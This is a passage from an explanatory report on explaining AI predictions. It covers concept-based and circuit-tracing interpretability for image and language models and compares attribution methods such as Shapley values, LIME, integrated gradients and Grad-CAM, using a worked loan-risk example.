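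Among the 192 people whose answers counted, those shown sorted images were right 80.8 per cent of the time, and those shown counterfactual images 84.5 per cent. The group shown highlighted regions was right about 32 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, and one participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Only 19 per cent of this group correctly called the background irrelevant. The patterns were only weakly related to the network's output, so better-chosen ones might have helped. But highlighting cannot separate a block's colour from its shape, because both are in the same place.

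All three studies used networks that are small by today's standards, and their percentages may not hold for current models or displays. But the problem of properties overlapping in one place arises with any model, and researchers have tried to get around it by looking for the properties inside the network.

### Learning a property from examples

Kim and colleagues start from a property that a person can name and ask whether the network is sensitive to it. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. A network calculates in layers, and each unit in a layer produces a number, its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a long list of numbers, or vector. To test whether stripes matter for the prediction "zebra", an analyst takes these steps:

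1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, a simple model that finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector for "striped".
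4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

Step 4 takes the dot product of two vectors. If h is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations and v is the concept vector, the sensitivity is ∇h · v, where the gradient ∇h contains the rate at which the score changes with each activation. For example, if a layer had only two units, a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1) for one photograph would give a sensitivity of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = +0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. This global measure counts a tiny positive sensitivity as much as a large one.

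Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a concept vector. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures and checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test ruled it out.

Whoever collects the pictures chooses the label "striped", but the vector also captures anything else the pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept they had labelled "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the "CEO" vector partly represented suits.

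In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had relied on, whereas people could not tell this from heat maps. The method also gave a plausible reason why a network that grades eye disease in people with diabetes often rated mild cases too severely. A certain type of aneurysm had a relatively high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. But TCAV can test only properties that somebody thinks of. If a network recognises zebras partly by the grass around them, the analyst will not find out without collecting pictures of grass.

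### Following one channel back to the image

Concept relevance propagation, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, first identifies the parts of the network that contributed to a prediction, and a person then names them. In an image network, these parts are channels, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across the whole picture.

The method extends an older one, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

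relevance passed from unit j back to unit i = (contribution of i to j ÷ total input of j) × relevance of j

If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second, so the total stays at 6. When this process reaches the pixels, it produces an ordinary heat map that combines the contributions of all the channels.

Concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of a single channel at one layer and sets the rest to zero before continuing to the pixels. This gives a heat map for that channel alone, and adding up the channel's relevance gives its share in the prediction. The software then finds the images in a collection where the channel was most relevant and crops them to the parts that mattered. Finally, a person looks at the crops and names the channel.

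For the woodpecker, the crops for one channel were all red, and those for another showed black or brown eyes. The researchers named these channels "red spot" and "black eyes", and the separate heat maps showed both features on the head. Two other channels responded to dots, which were on the bird's body. Dotted texture was the most important property for this prediction, although the head was brightest on the ordinary heat map.

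Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the crops. The names also depend on how the software selects the examples. They studied a network that partly relied on watermarks to recognise photographs of safes. The images that most strongly activated the responsible channels suggested the name "white strokes", but the images in which the channels were most relevant suggested "written characters". The second name is too narrow for one of these channels, which also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiders' webs by their threads.

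Two channels can also fit the same label but have opposite effects on a prediction. In another network, four channels responded to buttons and keys. The ones for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard keys did the reverse. An explanation that merged them as "buttons" would hide how the network distinguished remote controls from laptops.

To test the method, Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a thick black border around a picture had influenced a network's prediction. With channel heat maps and crops, participants recognised 89.1 per cent of the cases in which it had and 72.6 per cent of those in which it had not. The best ordinary heat maps, from Grad-CAM, gave 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. Another method, integrated gradients, gave 53.7 and 49.7 per cent, close to guessing, yet the people who used it were the most confident. Participants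 rated the channel explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in. They knew which flaw to look for, so the study does not show how many would have found it by themselves.

### Internal features of language models

Single units are harder to name in language models because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few patterns at a time, drawn from a large set. Researchers call these patterns "features" too, but this report uses the term "internal features" because they are part of the model's calculation, not its input.

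*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related network called a transcoder, which imitates what the model's layers calculate instead of only rewriting their activations. Its largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, and an average of 235 were active on each token.

Training produces these features without names. To label one, a researcher looks at the passages in which it is active, the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next, and the other features it is connected to. A feature that responds only to the word "digital" is easy to label, as is a "say Austin" feature, which makes the model more likely to write "Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Language models can also write the labels, usually from a handful of passages, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more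 reliable.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how such features led to one particular output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active internal features and the possible next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node added to another, calculated as the first node's activation times the connection's weight. A feature's incoming edges sum to its total input, much as the scores in the loan table sum to 35. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software removes the least influential nodes and edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

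Researchers then combine nodes with similar roles into groups, or supernodes. When a smaller test model studied alongside Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three because only the word's initial D mattered here. They might have had to keep them separate for another prompt, so a group's label depends on the prompt as well as the features.

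The best-known graph comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and a more direct route also ran from Dallas to the answer. An explanation that scored only the prompt's tokens could have credited "Dallas" and "capital", but not Texas, which isn't in the prompt.

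Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The graphs describe a substitute for the model, and the substitute's remaining errors appear as nodes that nobody can label. They also don't show how the model selects which earlier words to use. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

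A person needs one to two hours to label and group a full graph, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five passages and then sort the descriptions into groups, for roughly 5 to 60 cents a graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the middle step, such as Texas. It missed the step in two of the other three, and the third graph contained no such features. For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

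*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by what they do instead of by their descriptions. Two units belong together if the same prompt words activate them and they push the same outputs up or down. A third approach, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, sorts features by how they respond to varied prompts. On two graphs about capitals, its groups reached an average completeness of 0.83. This score measures how much of the important input in the graph comes from identified features rather than error nodes, so it does not test whether the names are right.

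### Does the label predict when the feature is active?

Researchers can test a label by giving it to someone who has not seen the feature's activity and asking them to predict where the feature will be active. In automated tests, one language model writes the label and another makes the predictions. Arora and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual values, where 1 is a perfect match. For eight groups of units in the Dallas task, a human expert's labels averaged 0.78 for which words activate a group and 0.65 for its effect on the output. The language models' labels averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because they wrote twenty labels for each group and the researchers kept the best.

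Patel and colleagues used a recognition test on 15 graphs that people had already labelled. A language model read a group's label and ten passages of text, then picked the five passages that it thought activated a feature in the group. It was right about 82 per cent of the time for both human-made and automatic groups of similar size, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When it instead had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions, it scored 81 to 83 per cent for the automatic groups and 67 per cent for the human-made ones. A language model had also written those descriptions, so it may have had an advantage in recognising groups that it had formed from similar wording.

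A label can score highly and still be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the available texts, the feature will be labelled "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score when tested on the same texts. In an informal check, about half of the labels were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

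An analyst could make the same mistake with the loan formula. Its last term, 5 × late payments × renter, is zero for homeowners, even those with late payments. An analyst who looked only at renters would see the term rise with every late payment and might label it "late payments". A good test of a label therefore includes cases where the label applies but the feature may be inactive.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether features whose labels refer to meaning remain active when a sentence is paraphrased or translated into Russian or Serbian. Because Serbian can be written in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, the effect of the script can be separated from that of the language.

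Arithmetic provides an even stricter test, because researchers can run every case. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly which pairs activated each feature. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" from text examples alone, but it actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They had made many mistakes of this kind, and they expect it to be much harder to tell apart, for example, dozens of features related to refusing a request.

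An accurate label may still fit too many features to identify one. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 internal features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of the features, and 82 per cent shared their label with at least one other. Two graphs could therefore both contain a node called "plural nouns" and share no features.

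These studies count different things, so their results cannot be combined into one failure rate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe internal features and checked the descriptions against existing automatic labels. They traced 43.5 per cent of the apparent errors to poor original labels. That is a share of the disagreements, not of all labels, but it means that many descriptions counted as wrong had only failed to match a bad label.

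### Does changing the feature change the output as the label implies?

A feature could be active whenever a text concerns Texas and still have no influence on the answer. Researchers test for influence by strengthening, weakening or replacing the feature and watching the output. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. The model named other state capitals when they weakened the "Dallas" group, and completed the sentence with something other than a capital when they weakened "say a capital". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

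Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B with labels written by language models. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. When the researchers switched off "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas". Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off one at a time, so the test provided little evidence about their labels.

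Other labels fail outright. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) studied a feature of a small Qwen model that was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which made "AI self-disclaimer" the obvious label. If that label was right, weakening the feature should have removed such disclaimers, and other settings should have left the answers unchanged. The researchers tried five strengths on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers each, and the results contradicted this prediction. The label described the texts that most activated the feature, but not what the feature did.

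Successful interventions also leave room for doubt. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest, so their results are better evidence about a group than about any single label in it. Two results from 36 + 59 show how easily a reader could be misled. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

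## Calculating the scores

The software must assign a number to the influence of each feature, whether the features are columns, sentences or patches of an image. The simplest way is to reset one feature at a time to its reference value and measure how far the prediction falls. In the loan example, resetting late payments lowers the applicant's risk score by 30 points, resetting renting lowers it by 10, and resetting income lowers it by 5. These drops sum to 45, but the applicant's score is only 35 points higher than the reference score.

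Working in the other direction also gives the wrong total. If the reference applicant takes on each actual value separately, the score rises by 20 for late payments, 0 for renting and 5 for income, a total of 25. Both errors come from the 10 points that late payments and renting add only in combination. Resetting counts these points twice, and building up from the reference misses them.

### The Shapley calculation

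To calculate Shapley values, the software first scores every mixture of the two applicants. Three features allow 2³ = 8 combinations:

| Features with the applicant's values | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Late payments | 70 |
| Renter | 50 |
| Income | 55 |
| Late payments and renter | 80 |
| Late payments and income | 75 |
| Renter and income | 55 |
| All three | 85 |

It then turns the reference applicant into the actual one by changing the features one after another. Three features can change in six orders, and for each order the table of scores shows how many points each change adds:

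| Order of changes | Late payments | Renter | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, renter, income | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Late payments, income, renter | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Income, late payments, renter | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Renter, late payments, income | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Renter, income, late payments | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Income, renter, late payments | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The 10 joint points go to whichever of late payments and renting changes later. Each changes later in three of the six orders, so each gets an average of 5 of those points.

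A formula gives the same averages without going through the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are d features in total and |S| in the set. The term v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S change before i. For late payments, S can be empty, renting alone, income alone or both, so the score is 1/3 × 20 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 20 + 1/3 × 30 = 25.

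Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that many methods that alter the input differ only in these weights. Resetting one feature at a time puts all the weight on the case where every other feature has already changed. The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, weights all sets equally.

### Why this average and not another

An average over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise. The argument for it is Shapley's proof that only one way of dividing the total meets four conditions:

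- Efficiency: the scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction for the reference. A reader can therefore treat +25 as part of the 35 points.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every combination get the same score, whatever their names or their places in the table.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. If the lender's data had a column for shoe size that the formula ignored, its line would read 0.
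- Additivity: if a model adds up the outputs of two other models, its scores are the sums of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) gives the case of several models that vote, where the scores combine with the same weights as the votes.

In the loan example, these conditions allow only one set of scores. The 35 points consist of 20 that appear whenever late payments change, 5 that appear whenever income changes, and 10 that appear only when late payments and renting have both changed. Additivity lets an analyst divide each part separately. In the 10-point part, income is a null player and scores 0. Symmetry requires equal scores for the other two features, and efficiency makes them 5 each. Adding up the parts gives 25 for late payments, 5 for income and 5 for renting. Sarpong and Commey explain that any model's predictions can be broken down into parts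 of this kind, so the same argument applies in every case.

Without symmetry, an analyst could always use the order late payments, renting, income, report scores of 20, 10 and 5, and still meet the other three conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) argued that symmetry is unnecessary if the scores are "consistent", meaning that a feature's score never falls when a model changes so that the feature adds more. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that this is wrong, because scores from a single fixed order are consistent too. Shapley values are therefore not the only scores with all the properties that Lundberg and Lee wanted.

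The conditions are also conventions, though reasonable ones. A loan officer could argue that renting is harmless by itself and only makes late payments worse, so late payments should get all 30 points. The eight scores are not enough to settle this, because the two features are interchangeable in the 10-point part. The proof also starts from the eight scores, which depend on the choice of reference.

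### Too many combinations

The three features in the loan example have eight combinations, which are easy to score, but 20 features have about a million and 30 have about a billion. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) count d × 2^(d−1) differences that the formula needs for d features. That is 12 for the loan example and more than 10 million for 20 features.

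In a linear model, the order in which features are added doesn't affect their scores, and each score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its reference value. The child-welfare model with 461 features therefore needs 461 multiplications instead of having to evaluate 2⁴⁶¹ combinations of features.

For a model without a shortcut, the software can average over a random sample of orders. In the loan example, each order gives late payments either 20 or 30 points, so the average over 100 random orders will usually fall between 24 and 26. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Each order requires about d runs of the model for d features, so the calculation can take a long time if the model is slow.

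The sum of the scores doesn't show how accurate such an estimate is. Even a single order gives scores that sum to 35, but they may be 20, 10 and 5 instead of the exact 25, 5 and 5. An explanation from sampling should therefore include the number of orders or a margin of error. Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. The 10 joint points then go once to late payments and once to renting, so two orders are enough to get the exact scores.

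TreeSHAP calculates the scores exactly and quickly for models built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends in a leaf that contains a number. A path with six tests involves at most six features, so the others don't affect whether a case reaches that leaf. TreeSHAP tracks how many combinations of features would reach each leaf of a tree. Because the scores are additive, it can add up the results for all the trees. According to Sarpong and Commey, the amount of work is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 1.2 million steps, even if the table has a hundred columns.

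### LIME: fitting a simple model

LIME starts from a different idea. A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one for inputs close to the case at hand, and a simple model is easy to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image.
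2. Make altered copies by removing random parts. For a text, the software deletes the words, and for an image, it turns the superpixels grey.
3. Run the original model on each copy and record the prediction.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: weight = exp(−D² / σ²). The kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose a small number of parts, K, with a method that drops the ones that explain little (the lasso).
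6. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, using only these parts. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a comment posted under a music video, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". A spam filter gives the comment a 99 per cent probability of being spam. In the altered copies of the comment shown, the probability stays at 99 per cent when "channel!" is present and is 17 per cent otherwise, so LIME gives "channel!" a large positive score and "visit" a score of zero.

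A list of the highest-scoring features can expose a poor model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably do much worse on messages from other sources.

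The loan example shows why LIME's scores need not sum to the prediction. If an analyst fits a linear model to the eight combinations and weights them equally, the coefficients are 25, 5 and 5, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted model has an intercept of 47.5 instead of 50, so it predicts 82.5 for the applicant instead of 85. No linear model can reproduce the joint effect of late payments and renting, and this one is off by 2.5 points on each of the eight combinations.

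Weighting the copies unequally changes the scores. If a copy's weight is halved for each feature set to its reference value, the coefficients become 26.7, 6.7 and 5. As the kernel narrows further, they approach 30, 10 and 5, the scores obtained by resetting one feature at a time. An analyst who reports LIME scores without the kernel width therefore omits part of how they were calculated.

For tables, according to Molnar, LIME's software draws new values from around the average of the training data, not around the case it is explaining. Its default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.3 for the lender. Molnar knows of no good way to choose the width, and shows a case where changing it turns a positive effect into a negative one. The explanation can also change when the analyst repeats the random sampling. Molnar recommends using LIME for tables only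 with great care.

Because LIME divides an image into parts, its heat maps, like others, also can't show a property of the whole image, such as the sepia tint that leads a model to label a photograph "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies, so that readers can see when the explanation is a poor match.

### KernelSHAP: the same fit with different weights

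Lundberg and Lee found that a fit like LIME's produces Shapley values if the analyst leaves out step 5 and weights the copies by this formula, in which k of the d features have the applicant's values:

weight = (d − 1) / [ (number of combinations with k features) × k × (d − k) ]

In the loan example, the weight is 1/3 for each of the six combinations that mix the two applicants' values. For the combinations with none or all of the applicant's values, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This forces the linear model to match the outputs for those two combinations exactly, at 50 and 85. Among the linear models that do so, the one with attribution scores of 25, 5 and 5 fits the other six combinations best.

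The weights become very unequal as the number of features grows. With ten features, a combination that changes only one counts 70 times as much as a combination that changes five. Small and large combinations are the most informative, because they show a feature acting almost alone or joining nearly all the others.

Lundberg and Lee call this method KernelSHAP. It usually fits a random sample of the combinations, and it works with any model. In their tests, it needed fewer predictions than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy. The method forces its scores to sum to the difference from the reference, so here too a correct total is no evidence that the sample was large enough.

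### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks for images have too many inputs for most of these methods. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so changing them one after another in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Gradients, which here are the rates at which the prediction changes with each input, take much less computation because software can calculate all of them in one pass back through the network.

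For the applicant in the loan example, the gradients are:

- late payments: 10 + 5 × renter = 15 points per late payment
- renter: 5 × late payments = 10 points
- income: −0.5 points per thousand

These are rates, so a common method multiplies each one by its feature's difference from the reference: 15 × 2 = 30, 10 × 1 = 10 and −0.5 × (−10) = 5. The total is again 45 instead of 35. The rate for late payments is 15 only because the applicant rents, and it would be 10 for the reference applicant.

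Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Networks contain many units that level off like this.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over the whole way from the reference to the input:

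IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, x is the input, x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 to 1. All the features move at the same time and in a straight line. In the loan example, the point at α has 2α late payments, an income of 40 − 10α and a renter value of α. The calculation for each feature is:

- late payments: 2 × ∫₀¹ (10 + 5α) dα = 2 × 12.5 = 25
- renter: 1 × ∫₀¹ 10α dα = 5
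- income: −10 × (−0.5) = 5

In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. If it takes 50 steps and uses the gradient at the end of each, the scores are 25.1, 5.1 and 5.0. They sum to 35.2, and the extra 0.2 is error introduced by the steps. Checking the total is therefore useful for integrated gradients, but not for KernelSHAP. Integrated gradients requires a model that accepts values between those of the two applicants, such as a renter value of 0.5. It doesn't suit decision trees, because their predictions change in jumps and have a gradient of zero nearly everywhere.

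### When the two methods disagree

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the loan example because its formula never multiplies a feature by itself. Hama and colleagues prove that they also agree for some wider classes of formula, but not in general. For x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), neither feature adds anything without the other, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. On the straight path, the gradients are 2α² for x₁ and α² for x₂, so integrated gradients give 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

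Both answers sum to 1, and both methods meet the four conditions when these refer to the model's formula. Sundararajan and Najmi identify further conditions that distinguish the two methods. Integrated gradients meet "proportionality": if a model uses only the sum of its features and the reference is zero, the scores are in proportion to the feature values. For example, the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1) is 216. Integrated gradients divide it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Shapley values instead guarantee that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score.

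The two methods differ more on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with both references at zero. Integrated gradients give the whole score to the 1, because that input limits the output at every point on the path. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". An engineer looking for the bottleneck would want integrated gradients, while someone asking which inputs were needed at all would want Shapley values.

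The two methods also test the model on different inputs. For a photograph with a black reference, integrated gradients use darker versions of the whole picture, whereas Shapley values use pictures with some pixels blacked out and the rest unchanged. The network's training data may have contained nothing like these partly blacked-out pictures.

### Passing scores back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the rule for dividing relevance described with the woodpecker photograph, needs only one backward pass through the network. It starts from the prediction, so its scores sum to the prediction rather than to the difference from a reference. For a network that reproduced the loan formula, the total would be 85 instead of 35, as long as no relevance went to constants inside the network. The rule divides by each unit's total input, which makes the scores unstable when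 that total is close to zero, so a common variant adds a small number to the total.

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the difference back through the network. Deep SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values by calculating these values for small pieces of the network and chaining the results.

Methods of this type can give different scores for two networks that always make the same predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with x₁ × x₂ × x₃, where all three features are 1 and their references are 0. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, Deep SHAP gives half the score to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, x₁ gets half instead. Each feature's Shapley value for the whole product is 1/3 in both cases.

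Sources disagree about which methods have this problem. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT and relevance propagation as unaffected under their standard rules, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) follows Sundararajan and colleagues in saying that both fail. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample, which rules out a general guarantee, although particular networks and rules may still be safe.

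Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from one of the last layers of an image network. Each channel's weight is the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in that channel. At each position, Grad-CAM multiplies every channel's activation by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and activations of 4 and 5 at some position, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 there. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. Because negative totals become zero, the map hides regions that counted against the class, and its values don't sum to the prediction.

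### Cutting the input differently

All of these scores depend on what counts as one feature. In the product of three features, each gets 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ have 2/3 between them. If an analyst merges x₁ and x₂ into one feature before the calculation, only two features remain. Neither adds anything alone, so each gets 1/2. The combined score of x₁ and x₂ falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model and the input are the same.

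A lender could run into this effect when it turns a category into columns. Suppose everyone either rents or owns, the software stores this in two columns, and the last term of the formula is 5 × late payments × rents × (1 − owns). Every applicant gets the same risk score as before. But the 10 joint points now require changes in three columns instead of two, so each column gets 3.3 of them. Late payments drop from 25 to 23.3, and the two housing columns together get 6.7 instead of 5. Adding the housing scores for display shortens the explanation but doesn't restore the original numbers. To get 25 and 5, the software has to switch both housing columns together during the calculation.

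When features interact only in pairs, as in the original loan formula, merging two of them gives a feature whose Shapley value is the sum of theirs and leaves the other scores unchanged. Language and image models combine many inputs at once, so grouping words into phrases, or small regions into larger ones, can shift scores from one part of the input to another.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values approach integrated gradients, the other main method, as each feature is changed in ever smaller steps. For x₁² × x₂, raising each feature from 0 to 1 in a single step and averaging over both orders gives x₁ a share of 0.50. With two half-steps per feature, averaged over all orders of the steps, the share is 0.58. As the steps get smaller, it approaches the integrated gradients value of 0.67.

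In real data, grouping the values of a single feature can matter even more, as it did when binning moved age from first to fifth place. When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category, the score for race could fall almost to zero. They warn that a company could use such recoding to hide a model's reliance on race from an auditor, without retraining the model or changing its predictions much.

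### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Work for one explanation | Loan scores: late payments, renter, income | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting one feature at a time | Predictions | d + 1 runs | 30, 10, 5 | No fixed total |
| Exact Shapley values | Predictions | 2^d runs | 25, 5, 5 | Difference from the reference |
| Sampled orders | Predictions | About d runs per order | Close to 25, 5, 5 | Difference from the reference |
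| KernelSHAP | Predictions | One run per sampled combination | 25, 5, 5 with all eight combinations | Difference from the reference |
| TreeSHAP | The trees | About T × L × D² steps | Not a tree model | Difference from the reference |
| LIME | Predictions | Often thousands of runs | 25, 5, 5 with equal weights | No fixed total |
| Gradient × difference | Gradients | One pass back | 30, 10, 5 | No fixed total |
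| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 passes | 25, 5, 5 | Difference from the reference, apart from step error |
| Relevance propagation | All layers | One pass back | Depends on the network | The prediction |
| Grad-CAM | One late layer | One pass back | Image networks only | No fixed total |

The type of model usually narrows the choice of method. For a table with up to about 20 features and a fast model, it makes sense to calculate Shapley values exactly. TreeSHAP is the natural choice for tree models, and integrated gradients suit networks with thousands of inputs. KernelSHAP or sampled orders can be used for models that an analyst can only query. LIME is useful when readers need a very short list and don't need scores that add up to an exact total.

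Sometimes an analyst can't query the model. Outside researchers who study COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, have only a record of its predictions. Hama and colleagues build on a method that needs only such records, cohort Shapley, which replaces v(S) with the average prediction for records that resemble the case on the features in S. They add a version based on integrated gradients, whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of records times the number of features. They ran it on chemical data with 1,024 features, far too many for an exact calculation. Because the method compares records instead of altering inputs, it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses.

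The table leaves out the uncertainty in the formula's coefficients. The lender fitted the formula to one set of past borrowers, and another set would have given slightly different coefficients. If the coefficient for late payments were 11 instead of 10, the applicant's score for them would be 27 instead of 25. Using more orders or combinations can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the data used to fit the formula.

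*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides confidence intervals for global scores, specifically the average absolute or squared SHAP score of a feature. Averaging the scores of a fitted model gives biased results, so the method estimates the bias and corrects for it. Absolute values need an extra step because their graph has a sharp corner at zero, which the method replaces with a smooth curve.

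These intervals describe the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not the behaviour of one particular model. They also don't apply to scores for a single case, such as the applicant's +25. Whitehouse and colleagues mention an earlier method that covers single cases, but it needs more data for the same precision and assumes that scores change smoothly from one case to the next. A lender can therefore more easily attach a margin of error to the claim that late payments matter most among borrowers in general than to one line of an applicant's explanation.

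## Choosing what the prediction is compared with

The loan scores of 25, 5 and 5 hold only for one reference applicant. Suppose the lender replaces this person with someone who rents but has the same income of 40 thousand and no late payments. The new reference applicant also scores 50, because renting adds points only in combination with late payments. Late payments now get 30 points, renting 0 and income 5. The loan applicant and the new reference applicant both rent, so renting can't explain any difference between their scores, and all 10 joint points go to late payments.

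| Reference applicant | Reference score | Late payments | Renter | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, income 40, doesn't rent | 50 | +25 | +5 | +5 | +35 |
| No late payments, income 40, rents | 50 | +30 | 0 | +5 | +35 |
| No late payments, income 0, doesn't rent | 70 | +25 | +5 | −15 | +15 |
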